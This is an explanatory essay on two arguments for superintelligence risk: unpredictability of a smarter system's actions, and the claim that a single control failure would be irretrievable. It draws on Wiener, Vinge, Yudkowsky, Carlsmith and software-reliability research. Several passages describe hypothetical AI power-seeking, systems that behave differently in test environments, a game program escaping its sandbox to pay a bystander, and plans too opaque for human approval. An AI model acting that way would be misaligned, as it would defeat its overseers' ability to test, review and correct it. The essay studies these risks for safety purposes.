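# The unpredictability of superintelligent AI and the claim that one failure could be catastrophic

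## The two claims and the terms they use

A superintelligence is an AI system that outperforms the best humans in almost every kind of intellectual work, including planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one. People who think building one would be dangerous often rely on two claims. The first is that nobody could predict what such a system would do, because it would be more intelligent than anyone who tried. The second, the single-failure claim, is that one failure to control the system would be enough to cause a catastrophe, because nobody could undo the harm. The claims often appear together in writing on AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, so they are easy to mistake for one claim, though they are distinct.

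The words "almost every" in the definition exclude systems that excel at only one task. IBM's Deep Blue played chess better than any human but could not have sorted the mail, an example that Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) use in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* to distinguish narrow AI from general AI. (The second author's name is evidently a joke about Microsoft's spelling checker.) *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as systems that beat people at virtually any cognitive task and can also act in the physical world. The AI systems of October 2026 do not meet that standard, though they already do better than most specialists at some work in mathematics and programming. Some researchers expect superintelligence within a few years, while others, as Nielsen notes, think it is many decades away.

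Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. A system can fall short of this because it lacks competence or because its objectives are wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses "misaligned" only for behaviour that comes from a fault in the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price has failed in competence, since it was still pursuing the profit its owner wanted. Carlsmith compares an employee who gives a bad presentation with one who steals from the company. The thief is more worrying because he may be very good at stealing and has a reason to hide it.

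"Catastrophe" covers a range of outcomes. The lower end, in Nielsen's account, is an event that might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without directly causing extinction. He adds that such an event could still lead to extinction later, through war or the collapse of infrastructure. The upper end is existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith, following the philosopher Toby Ord, defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith argues that this would include AI systems permanently disempowering humanity, which could happen without everyone being killed.

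An irretrievable failure is one after which those affected cannot repair the damage or try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for some two decades, proposed the word because he found that people kept misreading the phrase "you only get one try". Whether a failure is irretrievable depends on whose failure it is. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. Yudkowsky (2026) points out in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that the managers and scientists who had staked part of their careers on the mission had no second chance, while humanity carried on unharmed. It also depends on how much counts as one attempt. A shoe company can redesign a bad shoe many times, but the founders of an ordinary startup get one attempt at making the company succeed before the money or the staff's hope runs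 out. In the single-failure claim, the attempt is the whole effort to build and control a superintelligence, and nobody would get a second chance if it failed.

### Actions, outcomes and properties

Suppose a friend is driving you to the airport. You might predict her actions, such as turning left at the second light and then taking the ring road. You might predict the outcome, such as being in the departures hall by noon. Or you might predict a property of the drive, meaning a condition that will hold whatever she does. For example, if the maker fitted the car with a speed limiter, you might be confident that it will never go above 110 kilometres an hour.

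The example of the drive comes from *Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which points out that the passenger is in an odd position because she knows where the process will end but cannot name the steps that lead there. When the driver is smarter than the passenger, this position is called Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In most predictions, the rule that gives the result also gives the steps. If a coin lies heads up on a table and turns over once a minute, the same rule predicts that it will show heads after a hundred minutes and which face it will show at every minute in between. A result can also be easier to predict than the steps when no mind is involved. A reader in the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, yet anyone can predict that a long run of tosses will come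 out close to half heads.

Predicting a property means being right about everything the system could do. To be sure that a speed limiter will always keep a car under the limit, you have to be right about every drive the car could make, though you don't need to know which route it will take or where it will end up. A limiter that only cuts engine power, for example, will fail on a steep enough downhill. For an AI system, an equivalent property would be that it never deletes a file, whatever task it is working on and however it does it.

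The careful version of the claim that people could not predict a superintelligence is about its specific actions. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He accepts that people may be able to predict its overall results, and that statistical guesses about its actions can do better than chance. Unforeseen actions are also not necessarily unwanted. The designers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, did not foresee its every move, but, as Carlsmith observes, they intended it to play well, and the surprising moves were part of playing well.

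### The joined argument

Together the two claims make an argument with four premises.

1. People cannot predict a superintelligence's actions.
2. So they cannot rule out the harmful ones by listing them in advance.
3. Every safeguard fails at some time.
4. A superintelligence would be powerful enough that nobody could correct one failure.

Therefore one failure could be catastrophic.

The second premise applies the first to a familiar safeguard, the list of forbidden acts. A bank can forbid its tellers to open the vault alone because it has a fair idea of what a dishonest teller might try. Carlsmith worries that a superintelligence may consider many options that no human would, and a list written by humans would omit the options they had not imagined. Yampolskiy quotes a milder claim about present-day bots, that it may not be feasible to write a specific control for every activity. The premise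 covers only lists of actions, not attempts to establish a property of the system, such as that it never deletes files.

In the third premise, a safeguard is anything meant to keep the system from doing harm, such as a computer with no outside connection, a program that watches for suspicious behaviour, or an off switch. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call their version of the premise the Fundamental Theorem of Security and add, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." They support it with a long list of historical failures, from picked locks and prison escapes to counterfeit money and hacked computers.

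The single-failure claim, and so the fourth premise, comes from the same 2016 paper. According to the paper, people get another chance to do better with an ordinary security system, but would get only one chance with a superintelligence. The reason has to do with power. Carlsmith describes systems that use their abilities, perhaps including the ability to copy themselves, to gain and keep power, and that become harder to stop as their power grows. Such systems could eventually gain what theorists call a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which an AI system, or a group of them, could disempower humanity if it tried.

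The first two premises belong to the claim about prediction, and the last two to the claim about failure. The conclusion relies on the last two. A safeguard can fail even against behavior that is easy to predict, so someone who rejected the first premise could still reach the conclusion from the third and fourth. The first two alone could only support the conclusion that a superintelligence will eventually do something nobody thought to forbid, which might be harmless.

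The word "could" in the conclusion also leaves the probability open, so people who accept every premise may still disagree widely about how likely the failure is and how soon it might come. Carlsmith, who set out a different argument in six premises, assigned a rough probability to each and arrived at about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of the kind he describes by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

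### Why neither claim implies the other

People foresee some failures and not others, and both kinds include some they can recover from and some they can't.

Many failures are both predictable and recoverable. In a list of forecasts about narrow AI, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker predict that joke-writing software will occasionally produce jokes that aren't funny. This is surely right, and the software can recover by writing another joke.

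A predictable failure can also be impossible to recover from. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of a giant asteroid about to hit the Earth. Astronomers could predict the time of impact, but that would not help if nobody could deflect the asteroid. Another reader replied that much depends on how early the warning comes. With enough time, engineers could send one mission, see how it changed the asteroid's path, and send a second.

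An experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, which Carlsmith cites, produced a failure that was unpredictable but recoverable. Ofria was evolving simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. He had the program pause after each mutation, measure the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and delete any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The population then evolved organisms that stopped replicating in the test environment and started again outside it. When Ofria noticed, he randomised the test environment's inputs to make it harder to distinguish from the main environment. The organisms then evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test. Ofria had not expected any of this, but it all happened inside a program that he could stop, change and run again.

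The fourth combination is a failure that nobody foresaw and nobody could put right. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. Nielsen (2026) reports in *Which Future?* that the unexpected fallout caused many deaths, though the exact number is disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The weapons programme could recover from the error because the designers could correct their calculations before the next test, but the deaths were irreversible. Under the joined argument, losing control of a superintelligence also belongs in this fourth group, except that nobody would be left to correct the error afterwards.

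### What an ordinary engineering failure allows

Most engineering failures leave somebody in that position. When a bridge falls, a plane crashes or a rocket explodes, the harm may be terrible, but it is, in Carlsmith's phrase, "limited, contained, and passive". Investigators can collect the wreckage and work out the cause, and the manufacturer can then change the next version. Most technologies that people now regard as safe went through many such failures first. The expense also gives companies a reason to learn from them. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, according to Carlsmith, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

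Software engineers go through the same cycle faster and on purpose. They assume that any complicated program contains bugs, so they give a nearly finished version to advanced users, wait for complaints and fix what they can. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out that even an attacker who gets past a typical security system may reach only a small amount of the data. They say the damage is usually unpleasant but tolerable, though someone may die.

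Societies also mostly permit new technologies and deal with problems as they arise. For example, governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on the chemicals that caused it. Nielsen thinks this approach has a good record. He names asbestos, leaded petrol and climate change as hard cases, but says that for each one there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame.

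All of this depends on the third word in Carlsmith's phrase. Wreckage from a crash stays where it fell. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it doesn't try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up. Carlsmith thinks a misaligned and highly capable AI system is more like an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and becomes harder to contain as it spreads. If such a virus had a significant chance of killing nearly everyone, people would need to store it under far higher safety standards than they apply to bridges or planes. Carlsmith would require the building that held it to withstand a nuclear attack, which nobody requires of a bridge.

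## Predicting the result but not the move, 1950–2015

The idea that a machine might surprise the people who built it is older than any research on AI safety. It began as an answer to Ada Lovelace. In an 1842 memoir about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, she wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". This seems to imply that anyone who knows a machine's orders can predict what it will do.

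The mathematician Alan Turing rejected that last step. Turing (1950) considered a version of Lovelace's objection that says a machine can never "take us by surprise", and he answered that machines surprised him very often. Usually it was his own fault. He would assume that the voltage was the same at two points in a circuit, forget that he had assumed it, and then be surprised by the result of the experiment. He expected a critic to reply that the surprise was a creative act of his own mind and no credit to the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book also requires such an act.

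Turing thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a person who learns a fact immediately learns everything that follows from it. Someone who knows the rules of long multiplication still has to do the work to find the product of two twenty-digit numbers.

He had also set up a small program on the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. Nobody would call this program intelligent, and it had no goal, so a machine can be unpredictable without either. Someone who couldn't predict its next number also had no larger result to predict instead. Later writers pointed out that a chess program is different in this respect.

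### Wiener, Samuel and the checkers program

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), thought this kind of surprise could be dangerous. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine which has not been put into it. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from it, that a machine must always remain under its maker's control.

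Wiener's main evidence was a type of program that IBM had developed to play checkers. The simplest game-playing program scores each legal move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and mobility, each with a fixed weight, and makes the move with the highest score. An opponent soon notices how rigid it is. A learning program also periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have best matched the winning games, and adopts them. Tricks that used to beat it may then stop working. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them, with tactics that "may be quite unforeseen".

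Wiener granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build, given enough time, but he worried that they might not have enough. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however well he understands the car afterwards. Wiener also compared people in charge of a very fast machine to patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand up because they can't sense their body's position. Similarly, people might have a working off switch and not learn until too late that they should have used it.

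Wiener also worried about the goals people give machines. In his example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener took the same moral from W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. If people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

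The most serious case Wiener considered was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival. This is an early description of a system whose worst failure nobody could learn from. Wiener used the example to show how hard such a machine would be to program, and did not claim that every powerful machine would be like this.

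*Science* published the article in May 1960 and, in September, a refutation by Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a checkers program of this kind. His *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) had reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program after 8 or 10 hours of machine playing time. But he thought Wiener had drawn the wrong lesson. He wrote that a machine has no will and is "not a genie", and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from the programmer's by rules the programmer has laid down (excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He also defended the belief that Wiener had attacked, writing that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in" (quoted in Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*).

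Samuel's own program is hard to reconcile with that sentence. He gave it the rules, a sense of direction and a list of factors that might matter in checkers, but he did not know how much weight each factor should have, or even whether it should count for or against a move. The program found the weights by playing. Samuel could correctly reply that the weights followed from rules he had written, but concluding that he therefore knew the weights, or the moves they would lead to, would be the fallacy Turing described.

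Samuel had a better case about goals, because the checkers program kept trying to win at checkers, as he had built it to do, however strange its moves became. But this doesn't answer the bottle factory example, where the factory also pursues exactly the goal its owner specified. Wiener objected that people specify things they don't want, which can go badly even if the machine has no will of its own.

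Samuel kept his view despite the argument and twenty years of progress in computing. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Yet he praised a 1952 paper by Wiener for locating the danger of machines in "our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than in any independent will. That description would fit the owner of the bottle factory quite well, so the two men may have disagreed less about what could go wrong than about how bad it could get.

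### Good, Vinge and the unknowable future

Wiener's machines beat their designers at one game. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good considered a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

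Good attached a condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". According to organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good, he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. But he declined to predict how the later machines would work. Ultraintelligent machines would design them all, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Samuel could at least say what he had put into his checkers program, but in Good's scenario people would write only the first program, and machines would write its successors.

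Vernor Vinge drew a much more sweeping conclusion from a problem he had first met as a fiction writer. He tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to work out what a character thinks and does, and an author who could do that for a much more intelligent character would already be that intelligent. In his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, Vinge quoted Good's argument and applied the problem to history. As Yampolskiy quotes the essay, writers who tried to extrapolate technology honestly now felt "an opaque wall across the future", beyond which everything was unknowable.

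A novelist writing about a brilliant general has to supply the battle plan, but a forecaster only has to pick the winner of the war. Two of the replies that Yampolskiy collects dispute Vinge on this point by naming things that people might still predict.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in a sphere that spread outward at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent superintelligences competed, he expected some of their behaviour to be predictable from economics, as it is for competing firms. He also thought that people might predict the final state of the world in some detail just by working out what the builders were likely to value. The builders would influence the superintelligence's values, and its technology would let it arrange the world to match them.

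This last prediction holds only if the builders succeed in giving the system the values they intend. If they fail, knowing what they wanted is little help in predicting what the system will do. Bostrom's argument therefore makes the future predictable only if alignment works, and people who worry about losing control are unsure that it will.

Michael Nielsen, who later wrote *ASI existential risk*, made a more modest proposal. He took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody could make useful predictions about a world with dominant AI, since people could at least rule out some possibilities, for example by using the laws of physics. Predictions based on physics hold whatever the system's values are, because no system can break physical laws. But they rule out very little of what people fear, since physics permits nearly every way of harming them.

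### A chess calculation

In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote two essays about the gap between what Vinge thought nobody could know and what his critics thought they could. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of the drive to the airport. *Expected Creative Surprises* describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes", in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. That balance is Vingean uncertainty. Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, later gave the name Vinge's Principle to the argument for the unpredictability of actions.

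If you could always predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. You can't play that well, so you can't always predict its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* restricts the argument to domains that are too complicated for perfect play. In tic-tac-toe, a person can learn the best move in every position, so a superhuman player couldn't play any better. In 2019 Yampolskiy turned the same reasoning into a formal proof about superintelligence.

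A reader on Arbital objected that you could predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out its computations with pencil and paper. This is correct in theory, and the principle allows for it by ruling out the aid of a machine. But the prediction would come too late to use during a game, which is Wiener's point about late understanding. If a program examined a million positions in one second and you worked through one a minute without sleeping, predicting its move would take you nearly two years.

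The second half of the balance, the predictable outcome, is easiest to see with numbers. Chess players have ratings on a scale that takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo. If D is one player's rating minus the opponent's, the formula for the player's expected score E is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is about 0.91. With a lead of 800 it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. If you ignore draws, this means that the stronger player wins about 99 games in 100.

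Now suppose that you are playing a program with a rating 800 points above yours, and it has 30 legal moves. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If the possible results have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula for the total uncertainty H is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

If you have no idea which of the 30 moves the program will make, you give each a probability of 1/30, and your uncertainty about the move is log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, the maximum for 30 moves. If you know enough chess to narrow the choice to three equally likely moves, your uncertainty falls to about 1.6 bits. Your uncertainty about who will win, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, is only about 0.08 bits. So even after narrowing the choice to three moves, you are about twenty times as uncertain about the next move as about the result.

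As your opponent gets stronger, you become more certain of the result but not of the moves. Your uncertainty about the result is one bit against an equal opponent, about 0.44 bits against one 400 points stronger, and about 0.08 bits against one 800 points stronger. If anything, a stronger opponent's moves are harder for you to guess.

The calculation depends on ratings from games that people have already watched the program play. A new superintelligence would have no such record, so people would need another reason to be confident about the outcome. Deep Blue's programmers had such a reason, because they knew how it chose its moves.

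### Why the surprise is different from noise

You might also have 4.9 bits of uncertainty about a roll of a thirty-sided die, which raises the question of whether an intelligent opponent's moves are just random from your point of view. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* addresses this with a thought experiment. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how probable you think each legal move is. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. At any single turn, you have the same expectations about both players. If you thought there was a 5% chance that Deep Blue would advance a certain pawn, there is a 5% chance that RandomBlue will advance it.

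But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. The difference is clearest when your opponent makes a move you thought very unlikely, such as leaving its queen where you can take it. If you are playing RandomBlue, it has drawn a bad move at random, so you take the queen and expect to win sooner. If you are playing Deep Blue, you should look for a trap. Deep Blue plays the move it calculates to be best, so when it makes a move you had rated as poor, the most likely explanation is that the move is better than you thought and your position is worse.

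So an unexpected move is good news if your opponent plays at random and bad news if your opponent is skilled, because an intelligent system selects its actions for their results. Even an action you didn't predict is evidence about the result you expected. Turing's program at Manchester behaved like neither player, since a rule fixed its numbers in advance and they served no goal.

Your beliefs about who will win can differ even when your beliefs about every move are the same, because you can't work out everything that follows from your beliefs. If you could, you would trace each possible line of play to its end and add up the probabilities, and the same probabilities for the moves would always give the same probability of winning. Nobody has the computing power to do this. You expect Deep Blue to win because you know what it is trying to do, and you hold that belief separately from your guesses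 about its moves. Assuming that people see every consequence of what they know is Turing's fallacy again, and Vingean uncertainty depends entirely on their being unable to do so.

Likewise, anyone who designs a system more intelligent than they are has to approve the design without knowing what the system will do in each situation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, that designers may still be able to predict the consequences of running such a system "by inspecting its design". Researchers who tried to formalize this adopted a rule that a designer, when reasoning about the new system (the successor), may refer to its particular actions only in general statements. These statements predict a property of the successor and have the form "for every action the successor might take, such-and-such will hold".

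### Skill without a known goal

The chess example works because everybody knows that the program is trying to win. Suppose instead that someone has tampered with it, so that it tries either to win or to lose, and you think the two equally likely. Whichever it tries to do, it succeeds 99 times in 100. The probability that it will win is now 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, which is 0.5. That leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the result, just as if you were playing an equal. Making the program stronger doesn't help, because the probability would still be 0.5 even at a success rate of 100%.

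So skill makes an outcome predictable only to people who know the goal. An unpredictable superintelligence is dangerous because it combines great competence with a goal that nobody knows. An incompetent system with the wrong goal would mostly fail, and its owners could correct it at leisure, but a highly competent one would probably achieve its goal, and people would learn what the goal was from the result. Wiener's bottle factory is a mild case, since the owner thought he knew the goal and had only failed to consider its consequences.

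If a system's past actions have all led to the same kind of result, observers can reasonably guess that it was aiming at that result and will aim at it again. You could tell this way that a stranger playing chess was trying to win. The inference fails if the system behaves differently when its situation changes, as Ofria's simulated organisms did when they stopped replicating in the test environment.

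Some of a superintelligence's behaviour may be predictable even if its goal is unknown. In an example from Arbital, people find a giant alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but they recognise metal pipes that keep their shape and superconducting cables that carry power efficiently, and they can tell that somebody designed it well. Energy is useful for many purposes, so a machine that gathers and distributes it efficiently probably serves one of them. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. This makes a superintelligence more predictable than Vinge allowed. It is not very reassuring, because resources and power are useful for almost any goal, and people need them too.

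### Strategies that nobody would recognise

Vinge's Principle is about moves in a game whose rules both players know. Outside a game, people may not know what moves are available. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls a system cognitively uncontainable in some domain if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice within the game, but he can easily contain it in the wider world because he knows that it won't knock the board over.

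A system doesn't have to be more intelligent than people to surprise them in this way. It may just search among options that people find hard to think about, and Yudkowsky suggests that most anecdotes about surprising AI programs are of this type. Surprising behavior in today's models is therefore weak evidence that they are more intelligent than their users. Turing's small program had already shown that even a very simple program can be hard to predict.

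Even a superior system can be containable if its domain is simple. A person who knows the basic strategy will always draw against a perfect player of tic-tac-toe. But Yudkowsky warns that a program is confined to a game only as well as the computer enforces the game's limits. He imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Such a program would have been playing in the real world all along, where nobody knows the perfect strategy.

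He also describes a stronger version of uncontainability. A system is strongly uncontainable when it can win in ways that people wouldn't understand even if they saw the plan in advance. His example is an air conditioner. Someone in the eleventh century might understand a plan to cool a house by running cold river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work.

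If people merely fail to think of a dangerous strategy, they could still protect themselves by making the system submit its plans for approval. This safeguard would fail against a strongly uncontainable system. Like people who see an air conditioner as just a box of pipes, the reviewers would look at a plan without understanding what it would do.

People disagree about how much of the world is like this. Yampolskiy quotes arguments for expecting strong uncontainability. One is that human psychology is complicated and partly unknown, and the ways people found to exploit it have often surprised others. Another is that people in the tenth century could not have contained people from the twentieth, though both had the same kind of brain, and nobody has shown that the present generation is the first to know all the important laws of nature. But some domains look well understood. Chemists know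 enough to be confident that no system, however intelligent, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, so the air conditioner example applies better to influencing people than to breaking the rules of chemistry.

### What a superintelligence could not predict

There are also limits on what a superintelligence could predict, which Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson set out in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023). They start from Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a sufficiently great intelligence could calculate the whole future from the present state of the world. They reply that many systems are chaotic, which means that a small error in measuring the starting state grows exponentially with time.

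Because errors grow exponentially, better measurements extend a forecast surprisingly little. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. If you make your instruments a thousand times more precise, the error takes about ten days to grow back to its old size, so you gain ten days of useful forecast. Another thousandfold improvement gains you only ten more. Quantum physics also limits how precise measurements can be. In practice, weather simulations become worse after about ten days than a guess based on the local historical climate. A superintelligence might do better than that, but in a chaotic system its predictions would still eventually fail.

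Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems can often be predicted even when the details can't, much as people know that July will be warmer than January. In more complicated systems, the statistics can change unpredictably too. They think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, and that this might make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate people. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic.

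Several readers replied that a superintelligence wouldn't need to predict a chaotic system to get what it wanted from it. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they build houses that keep them warm whatever the weather. A thermostat keeps a room warm without any forecast. An expert pinball player avoids the chaotic parts of the table and tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it. One reader went further and argued that chaos makes a system easier to steer, because a tiny push at the right moment can have a large effect on the outcome.

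These replies weaken the argument from chaos a good deal, but another reader pointed out that anyone steering a chaotic system has to keep watching and correcting it, and loses control once contact breaks. Wiener had made the same observation about people and their machines in 1960, when he described human action as a matter of feedback and worried that the feedback would arrive too late. Here the machine would be the one relying on feedback. If it could influence a person only by constant correction, the reader suggested, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to clear that person's mind. It is also harder to steer something that resists, and people who based their decisions on random numbers the system couldn't influence would be difficult to control through small pushes. The reader found the need for constant correction only mildly reassuring, because it limits how precisely a system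 could control people but does little to limit the damage it could do if it didn't need to be precise.

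## How engineers handle failures they cannot afford, 1946–2010

Engineers depend on feedback too, and much of it comes from failures. But the designers of flight controls, reactor shutdown systems and hydrogen bombs could tolerate very few failures. They tested what they built, added safety margins and backups, and tried to run organisations that learned from small accidents before a large one happened. These methods have made flying very safe. Each has limits, though, and engineers can calculate the limits of testing.

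### How long a test would have to run

Regulators commonly require that a critical system on a civil airliner have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met this standard, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a given system over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

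Suppose you test a flight computer for T hours and nothing goes wrong. If it fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour, the probability of a clean test is

e^(−λT)

To find the highest rate that the test leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%. Then λT is almost exactly 3, so

λ = 3/T

After 3,000 hours of testing without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about one per thousand hours. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have had less than a 5% chance of finishing without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

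In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement, that a system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that barely met it would fail once every 10 billion hours on average, so a tester would expect to wait 1.1 million years to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but the systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

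Programmers also repair the faults they find, so perhaps they could reach the standard by steady improvement. Butler and Finelli checked this against data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to less than 0.001 over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the airliner standard once the programmers had removed 23 bugs. Waiting for the twenty-third bug to show itself would take about 340,000 years. (The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.)

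Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because engineers find and fix the bugs that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, and ruling that out by testing requires running the program for a long time again.

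Faster computers have helped somewhat. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their argument and wrote that engineers could now simulate far more hours of operation than in the early 1990s. But engineers then have to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is correct. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, while a later reactor design called for no more than once in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that some readers had taken their argument as a defence of existing practice. These readers said that since nobody could demonstrate the required reliability, regulators were right to certify software on evidence that its makers had followed good procedures. Littlewood and Strigini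 thought people should either admit that their confidence was limited or openly set a less demanding requirement, as a political decision about acceptable risk.

The 3/T rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. Ofria's simulated organisms broke this assumption by replicating slowly only in the test environment, and more hours of testing there would have made the result more misleading. The rule shows how much confidence a clean record justifies if the system behaves the same way afterwards, but it provides no evidence that the system will do so.

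One alternative is to predict a property of a program by proving mathematically that the program always satisfies some condition. Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that this is practical only if engineers design the system for formal proof from the start. Proof avoids the need for hundreds of thousands of years of testing. But a proof applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini noted that, as of 2011, nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

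### Margins, backups and common causes

The designer of a bridge who expects a load of 100 tonnes may build it to carry 300. She doesn't need to know exactly which trucks will cross, or which of her estimates is slightly wrong, because the extra strength covers many errors at once. This works because the danger grows with the load, which she can measure. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no equivalent of load. It fails on particular combinations of events that nobody thought of, and these need not be extreme. A program may handle ten thousand inputs correctly and fail on the next one, which looks no harder than the rest.

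Redundancy seems more promising. Suppose three computers control an aircraft and vote on each output, so that the system fails only if at least two of them fail together. If each fails with probability p in a given hour, and the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails is

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in 10,000, this comes to about 3 in 100 million, so the three computers together are much more reliable than any one of them. It is reasonable to assume that hardware wears out independently if the engineers put the computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies. The assumption doesn't hold for bugs, because three copies of the same program will give the same wrong answer to the same input.

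In 1978, computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification. Its supporters assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simple anti-missile system to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 tests. Then they ran all 27 programs on a million randomly generated cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested version.

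Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed on the same case. The statistics in the paper imply that this would have happened about 126 times if the failures had been independent. In two of the cases, eight programs failed together.

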